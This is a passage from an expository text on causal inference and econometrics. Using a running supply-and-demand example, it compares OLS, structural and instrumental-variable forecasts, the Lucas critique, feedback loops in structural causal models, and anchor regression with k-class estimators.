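| Rule | Statistical risk | Causal risk |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, forecast 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Structural, forecast -P | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The structural rule's prediction error is exactly U in both settings, so its risk is the variance of U. OLS predicts better when nobody intervenes, because the price then carries information about how keen buyers are. Once a regulator sets prices at random, the price no longer carries that information, and the risk of the OLS rule doubles to 2.67. Akbar and colleagues define the causal excess risk as the part of the causal risk that a better rule could avoid. For OLS it is 2.67 - 2 = 0.67. The remaining 2 is unavoidable for anyone who knows only the new price. Someone who also knows the old price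 can reduce it to 1.33, provided U persists.

Analysts usually choose between forecasting models by holding back part of the data and seeing which model predicts it best. The held-back days come from the same undisturbed market, so this test estimates statistical risk. It would favour OLS here, however much data the analyst held back. To estimate causal risk directly, the analyst needs an experiment or some other period in which prices did not respond to demand.

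Causal risk also describes only one kind of price setting. If a regulator raises prices mainly in towns with strong demand, the price is again informative about U, and the structural rule may no longer be the best. The structural rule minimises the largest possible risk over all ways of setting the price independently of U within its old range. If the interventions are shifts of limited size, a slope between the OLS and structural slopes can predict better, as a later section explains.

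### How an error in the slope becomes an error in the forecast

Suppose the estimated demand slope is b̂ and the true one is b. In the formula with a baseline, the forecast is then wrong by

(b̂ - b) × (new price - old price),

in addition to any error from the disturbance. For the town with a price of 1 and a quantity of 2, the correct forecast at a price of 2 is 1. An analyst who used the OLS slope of 0 would forecast 2, an error of 1. If the regulator set the price at 4, the correct forecast would be -1 and the OLS analyst would still forecast 2, an error of 3. With no change in price, any slope gives the right answer. Squared errors, and therefore the causal excess risk, grow with the square of the price change.

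The Fulton fish market illustrates the size of these errors. The conventional interval for its demand elasticity runs from about -2.0 to -0.2. If someone raised the price of whiting by 10%, this interval implies that sales would fall by between 2% and 17%. For a 50% price rise, the fall would be between 8% and 56%, even if the elasticity stayed the same at such high prices.

How much a more precise slope estimate improves a forecast depends on what the analyst is forecasting. After 200 days of data, the 2SLS estimate in the running example has a standard error of 0.21. If the regulator sets the price at 2 in a random town, the slope contributes a typical error of 0.42 to the forecast, while the town's unknown disturbance contributes 1.41, so a stronger instrument would hardly improve the forecast. But if the regulator does the same in 1,000 random towns and the analyst forecasts their average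 quantity, the disturbances nearly cancel and contribute a typical error of only 0.04. The slope error is the same in every town, so it stays at 0.42. A finance ministry forecasting the revenue from a national tax is also adding up many disturbances that largely cancel, so it has more reason to care about the slope than a single shopkeeper does.

### Does a structural coefficient mean anything?

In 1992, almost fifty years after Haavelmo's paper, a statistician and an economist still disagreed about whether these coefficients had a clear meaning. In *On Block-Recursive Linear Regression Equations*, Wermuth (1992) preferred systems in which every coefficient is also a regression coefficient, because statisticians know how to interpret those. She argued that in other structural systems, what the coefficients mean depends heavily on which variables the analyst leaves out of each equation, and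 has to be worked out again for each application.

One of Wermuth's examples has two equations that each omit one outside variable. The running market has this form if the analyst records both the taste shifter Z and the cost shifter W. Apart from its sign, Wermuth's expression for the coefficient in the first equation is a ratio of two regression coefficients. For demand, dividing W's coefficient in a regression for quantity (-0.67) by its coefficient in a regression for price (0.67) gives -1, the instrumental-variable estimate of the demand slope. Wermuth described the system's parameters as difficult to interpret and noted that they are undefined for some covariance matrices. In the market, they are undefined when an instrument is irrelevant.

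She also objected that removing one coefficient can restrict the data in more than one way. For example, if W drops out of the sellers' equation, it becomes unrelated to both price and quantity. We would expect this if sellers ignore the price of the raw material, since W then has no way to affect either one, even though it may look odd in a summary of correlations.

The journal printed comments with the paper. The statistician David Cox agreed that Wermuth's results showed how hard such parameters can be to interpret. Gerhard Arminger replied that people who use structural models usually want to know what happens to one variable if another changes by one unit, and seldom care which variables are independent. According to Pearl, the economist Arthur Goldberger said that the structural part of an equation gives the expected outcome "if x were fixed". Wermuth answered that the coefficients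 "cannot have the meaning Arthur Goldberger claims they have", because the structural part differs from the average outcome at an observed x. Goldberger and Wermuth both quoted Haavelmo in support.

In the running market example, the structural part of the demand equation is -2 at a price of 2. Goldberger would correctly call this the expected quantity if someone fixed the price at 2. Wermuth would object, also correctly, that the average quantity in towns with a price of 2 is 0. Pearl concludes that both sides were right, because a structural coefficient has no meaning as a property of the joint distribution, and statisticians then accepted only that kind of meaning.

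Wermuth's complaint is still partly right. The same data can fit several structural systems with different slopes (the identification problem), so the estimate depends on which variables the analyst leaves out of the equations. *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* (2013) credits Haavelmo with separating the definition of a causal parameter from its identification. A hypothetical experiment defines the demand slope even when the available data are not enough to determine its value.

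The confusion continued after the dispute ended. Pearl cites a widely used 2011 econometrics textbook that describes the effect of tougher drink-driving penalties on road deaths as a characteristic of the joint distribution of the two variables. By that definition, the effect of price on quantity in the market from our running example would be zero.

### What doctors mean by the phrase

Medical statisticians use "prediction under interventions" to mean predicting a particular patient's risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, contrast it with ordinary risk models, which predict outcomes for patients who receive the care that was usual when the data were gathered. The medical forecast resembles the one for the towns with a price of 1, because the doctor knows something about the patient before choosing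 the treatment.

Doctors can make dangerous decisions if they read an ordinary prediction model as showing the effect of changing a treatment. PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand, puts the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 11% for a certain woman who smokes and takes medicine for high blood pressure. Changing the entry for the medicine to "no" lowers the figure to 8%. The medicine is unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk. Patients with a history of high blood pressure were probably more likely both to receive it and to fall ill, and the model does not include that history.

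Another model, meant to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, assigned a low risk of death to those with asthma because hospitals had given such patients intensive care. The low risk was accurate as a passive prediction, but sending these patients home would have removed the care that kept it low. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the study, so a person may appear at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

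To predict under an intervention, researchers need an estimate of the treatment effect. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, found 13 papers in the health field with methods for doing this. Three took the effect from outside sources, typically clinical trials. The other ten estimated both the effect and the risk from observational data, mostly by assuming that patients' recorded characteristics account for every common cause of treatment and outcome. The review lists no methods that use instruments.

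Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, compared the approaches on 453,451 people in the PREDICT cohort. With an effect from outside, the calculation is

risk under the intervention = risk without it × relative risk.

This uses a baseline and an effect, like the forecast for a town, but multiplies them. The median five-year risk among smokers was 3.9%. In published studies, the relative risk after giving up smoking was 0.73, which implies a risk of about 2.8%. Changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker" in the ordinary model gave 2.5%. For lower blood pressure, the median risk fell from 4.9% to between 3.2% and 4.5%, depending on the causal method, so using a causal method does not guarantee a reliable forecast.

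Instruments are probably rare in this work for several reasons. A heart attack in five years cannot affect today's prescription, so there is no simultaneity like that in markets. The main difficulty is that sicker patients get more treatment, but medical records contain many of the reasons doctors prescribe. Common drugs have also been tested in randomized trials. An instrument would often give a less precise estimate of the effect than a trial would, and the estimate might apply only to the patients whose treatment the instrument changed. Researchers would still need a separate model for each patient's baseline risk.

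When these researchers find a strong instrument in their data, they may deliberately leave it out. Lin and colleagues excluded such variables from the characteristics they adjusted for, because including them can introduce bias. In the running market example, adding W to the OLS regression of quantity on price moves the slope on price from 0 to +0.5, further from the true -1. Holding W fixed removes the price changes that came from raw-material costs, which were unrelated to shifts in demand, and leaves those that came with changes in demand.

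Records and trials also have limitations. Records can easily omit a common cause, as the missing history of high blood pressure in PREDICT shows. Van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often small and admit only certain kinds of patients, so their results may not apply to the patient a doctor is treating.

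## When does an estimated equation survive the intervention?

All the forecasts for a price of 2 kept the demand equation Q = -P + U after the regulator replaced the sellers' equation with P = 2. They are right only if changing one equation leaves the other equations and their disturbances unchanged. A valid instrument does not guarantee this, because it is used to estimate how buyers responded while the data were being collected, and a new policy may change how they respond.

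### Autonomy

Ragnar Frisch called this property autonomy in a 1938 paper for the League of Nations. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, describe it as stability, meaning that an equation's coefficients stay the same when someone changes the variables in it. They add that a causal equation also needs a direction. In the machine with a coolant valve, temperature equals minus the coolant flow plus random heating. The equation still holds when rearranged to give the coolant flow, but warming the machine by a degree would not cut the flow by one unit. A demand curve works in both directions, because someone could also fix the quantity and see what price buyers would pay.

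Haavelmo explained in 1944 that autonomy is a matter of degree. A driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a precise relation between pedal position and top speed. That relation fails if part of the engine changes, but the laws of friction and heat still hold. In the running market example, the OLS line is like the pedal relation because it depends on how both buyers and sellers behave.

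In the theory of interventions, autonomy allows an analyst to delete one equation and keep the rest. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, asked what causal meaning a coefficient can have when variables determine each other. They treated the simultaneous equations as either an approximation to a chain of one-way steps, in which sellers react to buyers and buyers then react to sellers, or a description of the chain's equilibrium. *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations* (1963) gave a counterexample to this view, a simultaneous model with correlated disturbances whose equations are nevertheless causal.

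The method of deleting an equation remained in use after that argument. In the 1990s, Pearl and others expressed it in graphs, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Deleting the price equation means erasing every arrow that points to the price, which is written do(P = p).

### When sellers change their pricing rule

A policy can also change how strongly one side reacts to the other, without fixing any variable. Suppose a law forbids sellers from adjusting the price to the quantity they sell, so that their equation changes from P = 0.5Q + V to P = V. Buyers behave as before, so the demand slope is still -1. But the price no longer rises when buyers are keen, so it is uncorrelated with U, and the OLS slope moves from 0 to -1.

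The table shows what happens for other values of the sellers' slope c, with the same disturbances.

| Sellers' slope c | OLS slope | Slope with W as instrument | Effect of a tax of 1 on quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1.00 | -1 | -1.00 |
| 0.25 | -0.44 | -1 | -0.80 |
| 0.5 (the original market) | 0.00 | -1 | -0.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | -1 | -0.50 |

The old passive forecast predicts a quantity of 0 at any price. Under the new law, its average squared error rises from 1.33 to 3, while the error of the structural forecast, -P, is 2 both before and after. Refitting the OLS line to data from the new regime gives the right slope, but those data are available too late to help decide whether to pass the law.

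The last column shows the limits of forecasting a tax's effect from a regression of quantity on W. The original market's slope of -0.67 remains correct for any tax that doesn't change the sellers' rule. If the new law takes effect at the same time as the tax, the correct slope is -1. Reduced-form slopes combine the behaviour of buyers and sellers, so they remain correct when W changes but not when c changes.

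### When buyers change their behaviour too

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a more serious problem, which is that a new policy can change people's behaviour by changing their expectations, even if nobody intervenes in the equation describing that behaviour. According to Pearl, Lucas was criticising the macroeconomic models of the 1960s and 1970s, whose forecasts failed when policy changed. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for investment, whose effect depends on whether firms expect it to last.

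The running market can show how this works. Suppose the good keeps for a day, so buyers can put off a purchase if they expect a lower price tomorrow. Let F be the price they expect tomorrow, and write demand as

Q = -0.6P - 0.4(P - F) + U.

If the disturbances on different days are unrelated, a high price today doesn't help buyers predict tomorrow's. They always expect the average price, so F = 0 and the equation reduces to Q = -P + U. With a valid instrument, the analyst correctly estimates a slope of -1.

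The regulator now announces that the price will be 2 from today on. Buyers expect 2 tomorrow as well, so they have no reason to wait, and the average quantity is -0.6 × 2 = -1.2. The old slope gives a forecast of -2, which would have been right if the regulator had unexpectedly set the price at 2 for a single day. In general, if buyers expect a share s of today's price deviation to remain tomorrow, the demand slope is -1 + 0.4s. The slope that looked structural therefore changes when the policy changes s, but the coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same.

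Pearl replies that such failures come from using the wrong query. The regulator changes both today's price and what buyers expect, so the right query is do(I), where I stands for the whole policy with its side effects, rather than do(P = 2). A model that includes F gives the correct answer to both queries: -1.2 for the permanent price and -2 for the single day. Pearl holds that whoever poses the query must specify the side effects, and that the assumptions about what stays fixed should be written into the model. Otherwise, he argues, there is little point in estimating parameters, since someone must afterwards judge which of them will hold.

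This is a good answer to the claim that structural models cannot handle changes of policy, but it does not supply the missing numbers. The old data cannot separate 0.6 from 0.4 because F never moved. Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, describe the general problem that a causally important variable may not vary in the data. This does no harm while the variable stays constant, but once an intervention moves it, the analyst has no evidence about its effect. They note that Jakob Marschak addressed this problem in 1953.

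Sometimes other data can supply the missing estimate. If the raw material became permanently more expensive, and buyers knew it, they would expect the higher product price to last. Using such lasting cost changes as the instrument would give a slope of -0.6, while one-day changes would give -1. Both instruments would be valid, and the difference between the slopes would measure how much buyers shift purchases between days. An analyst forecasting the effect of a permanent price control should therefore look for lasting cost changes, even if brief ones are more common and give a smaller standard error.

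### How much structure does a policy require?

Marschak pointed out that many policy questions need only a combination of parameters, which an analyst can often estimate without knowing each one. According to Pearl, Heckman named this Marschak's Maxim. It means that, even given Lucas's argument, an analyst can sometimes forecast a policy's effects without a complete model of how everyone behaves. The table applies the maxim to the running market example. Only the last row uses the version in which buyers look ahead.

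| Policy | What the analyst must estimate | Change in average quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 1, sellers' rule unchanged | Slope of quantity on W | -0.67 |
| Price one unit higher for a day | Demand slope | -1 |
| Tax of 1, and a law that sets c to 0 | Demand slope | -1 |
| Tax of 1, and a law that halves c | Demand slope and old c | -0.80 |
| Price one unit higher for good | Demand slope for lasting price changes | -0.60 |

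If the law sets the sellers' new slope, the analyst doesn't need to know the old one, but if the law only halves the old slope, the analyst has to estimate both sides of the market. To predict the effect of the permanent price rise, the analyst needs only buyers' total response to lasting price changes, not how they shift purchases between days.

The same reasoning helps when a model fits the data badly. Pearl credits Marschak with the point that the misfit may come entirely from parts of the model that are irrelevant to the question. For example, a forecast based on a 2SLS estimate of demand can still be right even if the analyst has misunderstood how sellers set prices.

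Past variation is most useful when the new policy resembles it. Heckman and Pinto rank policy questions by how far they go beyond the data, from judging an existing programme to forecasting one that nobody has tried. Forecasts of untried policies motivated early econometrics, when economists had to plan for the years after the Second World War with models fitted to the Depression. Heckman and Pinto's example of a successful forecast is the economist Daniel McFadden's prediction of demand for a new transport system in the San Francisco Bay Area, which he made without past ridership data because none existed.

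### What does an intervention do to a loop?

Even if every equation is autonomous, the equations in a feedback loop may have no solution, or they may have one that the system never reaches. This difficulty does not arise in one-way systems, where the analyst can always calculate the variables in order, from causes to effects.

An equilibrium of the running market is a price and quantity that satisfy both equations. With demand slope b and sellers' slope c, there is exactly one equilibrium unless bc = 1. Whether the market reaches it depends on how the market adjusts. Suppose sellers set each round's price according to the quantity they sold in the previous round. Any gap between the quantity and its equilibrium value is then multiplied by bc each round, so it disappears only if bc is between -1 and 1. In the original market, bc is -0.5, so the gap halves each round.

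| Sellers' slope c | bc | Equilibrium change in quantity if U rises by 1 | What happens round by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.67 | Settles |
| 2 | -2 | 0.33 | Swings ever more widely |
| -0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Settles |
| -1 | 1 | None exists | Never settles |
| -2 | 2 | -1 | Runs away |

A negative c means sellers charge less when they sell more. With c = -1, buyers require P + Q = U and sellers require P + Q = V, which is impossible unless U equals V. With c = -2 a solution exists, but it implies that buyers buy less when they become keener. The market would move away from that point, so the figure of -1 is useless as a forecast.

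When c = 2, the market can still reach equilibrium if sellers adjust the price slowly enough. If they adjust it fully each round, a one-unit rise in U takes the quantity from 0 to 1, then to -1, 3 and -5, although the equilibrium is only 0.33. If they moved the price just a quarter of the way each round, the quantity would settle at 0.33. The equations are the same at either speed, so the analyst needs separate information about how fast the price adjusts. When c = -2, the quantity would still diverge under slower adjustment, but it would take longer.

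Interventions can therefore create or remove instability. Fixing the price removes the feedback loop, so the quantity is -p + U regardless of c. A rule that makes sellers react four times as strongly, raising c from 0.5 to 2, could make the market unstable. The formula b/(1 - bc) would still give a forecast of -0.33 for a tax of 1, but the market might never reach equilibrium.

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows which results for models without feedback also hold for models with feedback, including nonlinear ones. It also shows that a model with feedback may have no solution or several, and that an intervention can make a solvable model unsolvable. In one example, a variable offsets the feedback in a loop whose slopes multiply to 1. Fixing that variable removes the offset, so the equations contradict each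 other. A second intervention that breaks the loop removes the contradiction.

To avoid such problems, they define a class of "simple" models. A model is simple if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution given everything else. For these models, they prove that:

- every intervention that fixes variables leads to one definite probability distribution, and so does every counterfactual;
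- the model that results from such an intervention is again simple;
- the analyst can remove unobserved variables from the model without changing its predictions for the others;
- the graph shows which variables can affect which, and a modified rule for reading independence from the graph holds.

The market in the running example is simple whenever bc is not 1. That includes the rows with c = 2 and c = -2, so a simple model can still be unstable. The theorems are about solutions of the equations, so using them for a forecast requires showing separately that the system reaches the solution.

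The usual textbook market is not simple. In it, buyers and sellers each choose a quantity at the going price, and the price moves until the two quantities match. The price has no equation of its own, only this matching condition, so the two quantities do not determine it. Fixing the price suspends the matching condition but leaves the supply and demand curves in place, which may cause a shortage or a glut. An analyst has to decide which of the two markets describes the case before deleting any equation.

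Feedback also invalidates a simple test for a hidden common cause. Suppose that, in a one-way model, the outcome does not affect the price. If the average outcome at an observed price differs from the average when someone sets that price, an unobserved common cause must affect both variables. In the market example, which has feedback, the two averages differ even though U and V are uncorrelated. Bongers and colleagues know of no simple test for a hidden common cause of two variables in the same loop.

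*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) warns that an intervention on a summary variable may not correspond to any definite intervention on the details. For example, setting the average price of whiting at a dollar leaves open what each dealer charges, and if the dealers' customers respond differently to price, total sales will depend on those individual prices.

### Can causal graphs handle a market?

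Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether Pearl's methods are suitable for systems like this. Part of the disagreement is about the do-calculus, a set of three rules for turning a question about do(P = p) into one we can answer with observational data. In their original form, the rules require a graph of the causal relations that contains no loops.

Heckman and Pinto object that simultaneous systems are routine in economics but need special treatment in a theory designed for one-way graphs. They accept that "shutting one equation down" is logically possible, but say it "strains credibility" in many interlinked economic settings. They also object that the do-calculus cannot use assumptions about the form of an equation, such as linearity, which economists often rely on. In a 2014 paper, Pearl maintains that replacing an equation also works for simultaneous systems, though some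 calculations become more involved. However, that paper assumes graphs without loops throughout.

In the market example, Pearl defines the effect by replacing the price equation, which is equivalent to Heckman and Pinto's approach of putting a fixed price into the demand equation. Heckman and Pinto also show how to obtain the effect without replacing the price equation, using the instrumental-variable ratio. This requires an outside variable that is absent from the demand equation and a market that has an equilibrium. If bc = 1, the ratio doesn't exist, but a regulator could still fix the price, and Pearl's definition would still apply.

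Heckman and Pinto have a stronger case on how to estimate the effect. In this market, the do-calculus shows that setting W has the same consequences as observing it, since nothing in the market affects the price of the raw material. The effect of W is therefore -2/3 on quantity and 2/3 on price. But the rules of the do-calculus do not justify dividing one effect by the other, because the division assumes that demand is a straight line with the same slope every day.

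Heckman and Pinto demonstrate this failure in a model without a loop, where an instrument affects a treatment and a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, so feedback isn't the cause. Loops alone are also less of an obstacle than Heckman and Pinto suggest. Bongers and colleagues report that other work has extended the do-calculus to a class of models with feedback that includes every simple one. Pearl adds that researchers can combine graphs with assumptions such as linearity, and that they have used graphs to find instruments in systems with loops. The criticism therefore holds for the three rules of the do-calculus used alone, but not for causal graphs in general.

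Something similar applies to the regulator who sets a price of 2 in towns where it used to be 1. Heckman and Pinto say that such questions, which concern units selected by the treatment they already had, fall outside the do-calculus. But Pearl's theory of counterfactuals covers them, as his work with Balke on the coffee market showed.

Shutting down an equation is more believable in some systems than in others. An engineer can disconnect the controller and turn the coolant valve by hand, and the machine will respond to coolant as it did before. A government can impose a price, but sellers may then cut quality or stop serving some customers. Heckman and Pinto's doubts are strongest for people who influence each other, such as two friends who smoke. Paying one friend to quit sets that person's behaviour, but the other may react differently than if the friend had chosen to quit.

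## When does the causal coefficient predict worse than another?

Most changes to a market, such as a new tax or a rise in freight costs, are shifts that leave the feedback between price and quantity in place. The price therefore still carries some information about how keen buyers are, which a forecast based on the structural slope alone ignores.

Take again the rule that forecasts a quantity of sP from a price P in the running market. If nobody intervenes, its average squared error is 1.33 with the OLS slope of 0 and 2 with the structural slope of -1. If a regulator sets prices at random with variance m, which is the situation that causal risk describes, the error is

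2 + (1 + s)²m.

This is 2 + m for OLS and 2 for the structural slope, so the structural slope predicts better no matter how little the random prices vary. Under shifts, another slope may predict better than both.

### Shifts of different sizes

Suppose a local tax S varies from town to town, with mean zero and variance v, and is unrelated to U and V. A negative S is a subsidy. The sellers' equation becomes P = 0.5Q + V + S. The forecaster sees the price in each town but not the tax. Solving the two equations as before gives a forecast error of

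Q - sP = [(1 - 0.5s)U - (1 + s)(V + S)] / 1.5,

and its average square is

[2(1 - 0.5s)² + (1 + v)(1 + s)²] / 2.25.

The slope that minimizes this is -2v/(3 + 2v). It equals the OLS slope when v is zero and approaches the structural slope as v grows.

| Variance of the shifts, v | Best slope | Error with slope 0 (OLS) | Error with slope -0.5 | Error with slope -1 (structural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
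| 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | -0.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 4.5 | -0.75 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | -0.91 | 8.00 | 3.17 | 2.00 |

At v = 1.5, the OLS and structural slopes predict equally badly, and a slope halfway between them predicts better than both. This holds for any v between 0.5 and 4.5, so the forecaster can misjudge the size of the shifts by a factor of three in either direction and still do better with the halfway slope. The structural slope has the same error in every row because the tax does not affect U.

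All this assumes that the forecaster does not know the tax. A forecaster who does should predict -0.67S, as in the earlier calculation for a tax of 1, and would have an error of only 1.33 for any v. Compromise slopes are useful when a shift is not recorded in time to be included in the forecast.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, propose a way to find such a slope from past data. It requires an anchor, an outside variable that has shifted the system in the past and that the system does not affect. In the running market, the raw-material price W can serve as the anchor. For any slope s, a regression on W splits the residual Q - sP into a part that W predicts and a part that it does not. Anchor regression chooses s to minimise

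(average square of the part W does not predict) + γ × (average square of the part W predicts).

The analyst chooses the number γ. With γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, and the result is OLS. As γ grows, the method cares more and more about making the residual unrelated to W, which is the moment condition behind instrumental variables, so the result approaches 2SLS. With γ = 0 it gives the coefficient from a regression that holds W fixed. In the running market the slope works out as -(γ - 1)/(γ + 2):

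| γ | Slope | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | OLS with W held fixed |
| 1 | 0 | OLS |
| 4 | -0.5 | |
| Very large | -1 | 2SLS |

Computing the estimate takes one more step than OLS. The analyst regresses price and quantity on W, multiplies the fitted part of each by √γ, leaves the residuals unchanged, and runs OLS on the altered data. With γ = 4, this doubles the movements that come from the raw material, as if its price swung twice as far. The covariance of price and quantity changes from 0 to -2/3 and the variance of the price from 2/3 to 4/3, which gives the slope of -0.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the standard errors from this OLS regression are not valid.

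Their main theorem is that, for any slope, the quantity anchor regression minimises equals the largest average squared error over all shifts that act in the same direction as the anchor's past influence and have a mean square at most γ times as large. W has a mean square of 0.5, so γ = 4 covers shifts with a mean square of up to 2. This limit, the 0.5 already in the data plus an extra 1.5, corresponds to the table row where the slope of -0.5 is best. The theorem also holds for systems with feedback, as long as the equations have a unique solution.

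The forecast tends to be worse on days when W is far from its mean. If the data are normally distributed, γ also determines which percentile of the expected squared error given W anchor regression minimises. With γ = 3.84, it minimises the 95th percentile, the level that the expected error exceeds on only 5% of days. With γ = 2.71, it minimises the 90th percentile. These values of γ are the 95th and 90th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

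Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They used the date as the anchor, because demand varies from day to day for reasons the weather does not explain. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks and predicted each from the other four. A γ of about 2 reduced the 90th percentile of the daily errors the most, by 10% compared with OLS. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35. This agrees with the theory, which predicts a larger best γ for days with larger errors. With the best γ for each percentile, the improvement over OLS was greatest for the smallest and largest daily errors. But they chose γ using the blocks they were predicting, so a forecaster would probably have achieved less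 than the 10% improvement.

The original method uses squared errors, which do not suit every outcome. When a shop sells out, for instance, we know only that demand was at least as large as its stock. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends the method to such censored outcomes and to ordered categories. It replaces the squared error with the likelihood of the data and penalises correlation between the anchor and a more general type of residual. The paper also states the original guarantee for random shifts, which may vary from case to case, as the local taxes do, but must be independent of the disturbances.

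### Anchors that are not valid instruments

The theorem holds even if an anchor affects the outcome directly or affects the outcome's hidden causes. This is because the theorem is about forecasting after similar shifts, which does not require knowing how a shift reaches the outcome.

In the earlier case, a rise in the raw-material price W makes buyers fear a shortage, so they want half a unit more for each unit that W rises. Using W as an instrument then gives a slope of -0.4 instead of the true -1, even with unlimited data. But -0.4 predicts quantity better than the true slope does. When W rises by one unit, the price rises by 0.83 and the quantity falls by 0.33, so a forecast of -0.4P falls by exactly as much as the quantity. Its average squared error is therefore 1.36 however much W varies. The true slope has an error of 2.13 at W's current mean square of 0.5, and 4.5 if that mean square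 rises to 10.

Anchor regression needs weaker assumptions than 2SLS because it is designed for a narrower problem, but no value of γ recovers the demand slope. If a regulator sets the price, W's earlier relationship with the price no longer holds, and a forecaster who uses -0.4 will underestimate how much buyers cut their purchases. The analyst also cannot tell from the data whether the anchor is valid, because an invalid anchor produces the same output as a valid one.

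### An old family of estimators

The formula was not new. In 1958 Henri Theil had introduced the k-class, a family of estimators that includes both OLS and 2SLS. With H as the matrix that projects onto the instruments, as in the formula for 2SLS, the k-class estimate is

β̂ = (X'(I - κ(I - H))X)⁻¹ X'(I - κ(I - H))y.

Setting κ to 0 gives OLS, and setting it to 1 gives 2SLS. Econometricians mostly used this family of estimators to estimate structural coefficients from small samples, so they wanted κ to approach 1 as the sample grew. An estimator with κ fixed at 0.75 would never converge to the structural coefficient, so it seemed to have little use.

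Jakobsen and Peters (2022) prove in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* that the K-class estimator with a fixed κ between 0 and 1 minimises the worst prediction error over shifts that give the outside variables a mean square of up to 1/(1 - κ) times its past value. In terms of anchor regression, κ = 1 - 1/γ, so γ = 4 corresponds to κ = 0.75.

Anderson and Rubin's 1949 limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML), the best-known member of the family after 2SLS, does not have this guarantee. LIML chooses the coefficients that make the residual as unrelated to the instruments as possible and computes κ from how much of that relation remains. The resulting κ is never below 1, and with one instrument for one endogenous variable it is exactly 1, so LIML is the same as 2SLS. The two have the same distribution in large samples, but LIML has no mean, even with many instruments,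 because it occasionally produces huge errors. Wayne Fuller's 1977 version subtracts a little from κ to prevent these errors. With 200 days of data in the running market example, a usual choice gives κ = 0.995 and a slope of about -0.985 if everything else is at its population value. This small correction is meant to improve the estimate of the coefficient, not to protect against shifts of a particular size.

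PULSE, which Jakobsen and Peters add to the family, uses a test to choose κ. It takes the slope that best fits the existing data among those for which the test does not reject the hypothesis that the residual is uncorrelated with the instruments. With one slope and the Anderson-Rubin test, this is the point in the test's confidence set closest to the OLS estimate. In the running market example with 200 days, again with every sample quantity set to its population value, the 95% set runs from about -1.5 to -0.63, so PULSE gives -0.63. With 20,000 days it gives -0.96.

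If the raw-material price hardly varies, as in the earlier weak-instrument example, the set after 200 days includes the OLS slope of 0, so PULSE returns that slope. PULSE therefore avoids the extreme estimates that 2SLS can give. In Jakobsen and Peters's simulations with weak instruments, its estimates varied less than those of 2SLS and LIML. But a reader who mistook the result for an estimated effect would conclude that buyers ignore the price.

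PULSE is also an odd choice for forecasting under shifts. It guards against larger shifts as the analyst records more days of data, but the size of future shifts doesn't depend on the number of days recorded. Anchor regression gives the estimate of -0.63 with γ at about 6, and -0.96 with γ at about 70.

### Which interventions can past data prepare a forecaster for?

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, ask when observational data are enough to find the prediction rule with the smallest worst-case error. Their answer depends on what an intervention does to the link between the explanatory variable and its hidden causes. In the market, the reduced form P = (0.5U + V)/1.5 shows this link, where U is the hidden influence on both price and quantity.

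Setting the price at random removes the link. If at least one intervention in the set does this, the structural relation has the smallest worst-case error over that set. This follows from the two error formulas above, which give the structural slope an error of 2 under every shift and any other slope a larger error when the price is randomised.

The result shows how cautious a worst-case criterion is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a regulator will set prices at random with variance 1, and otherwise the local taxes have v = 1.5. The slope of -0.5 then has an expected error of 1.67, while the structural slope's expected error is still 2. A forecaster who makes many small decisions should prefer -0.5, but one who could not survive a single large error might not.

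A tax preserves the link because U still affects the price in the same way. The structural relation is generally not the best prediction rule for such shifts unless the shifts can be arbitrarily large. But an analyst who knows the structural relation can work out what the data would look like after each shift and then find the best rule, as in the table.

Other interventions change the link between the explanatory variable and a hidden factor without removing it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if an intervention can set the explanatory variable in proportion to that factor, no rule other than the structural one is safe. For any other slope, some model that fits the old data perfectly makes the prediction error arbitrarily large. This is possible because the hidden factor might be large with a weak influence on the outcome or small with a strong one, and the old data look the same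 in both cases.

The range of the new values also matters. If the explanatory variable stays within its old range, the analyst only needs to identify the structural relation there. Beyond that range, the analyst also needs an assumption about the shape of the curve, such as linearity. If the intervention works through an anchor, the analyst must also know how the anchor moves the explanatory variable. Suppose the raw-material price doubles to a level nobody has seen. Even if demand is certainly linear, how sellers would respond to such costs is unknown, so any slope other than the structural one could produce arbitrarily large prediction errors. Anchor regression avoids this conclusion by assuming that the anchor's influence is linear too.

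Christiansen and colleagues also show that a forecaster's worst error is never larger than the structural rule's if the interventions that occur are among those the forecaster prepared for, but it can be larger otherwise. In the market example, the slope of -0.5 is the best choice when preparing for v up to 1.5, but it predicts worse than the structural slope once v exceeds 4.5.

### Making instruments out of altered data

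The study of data augmentation by Akbar and colleagues, whose appendix on simultaneity came up earlier, applies the same compromise where no natural anchor exists. Their IV-like regression minimises

(instrumental-variable error) + α × (ordinary squared error).
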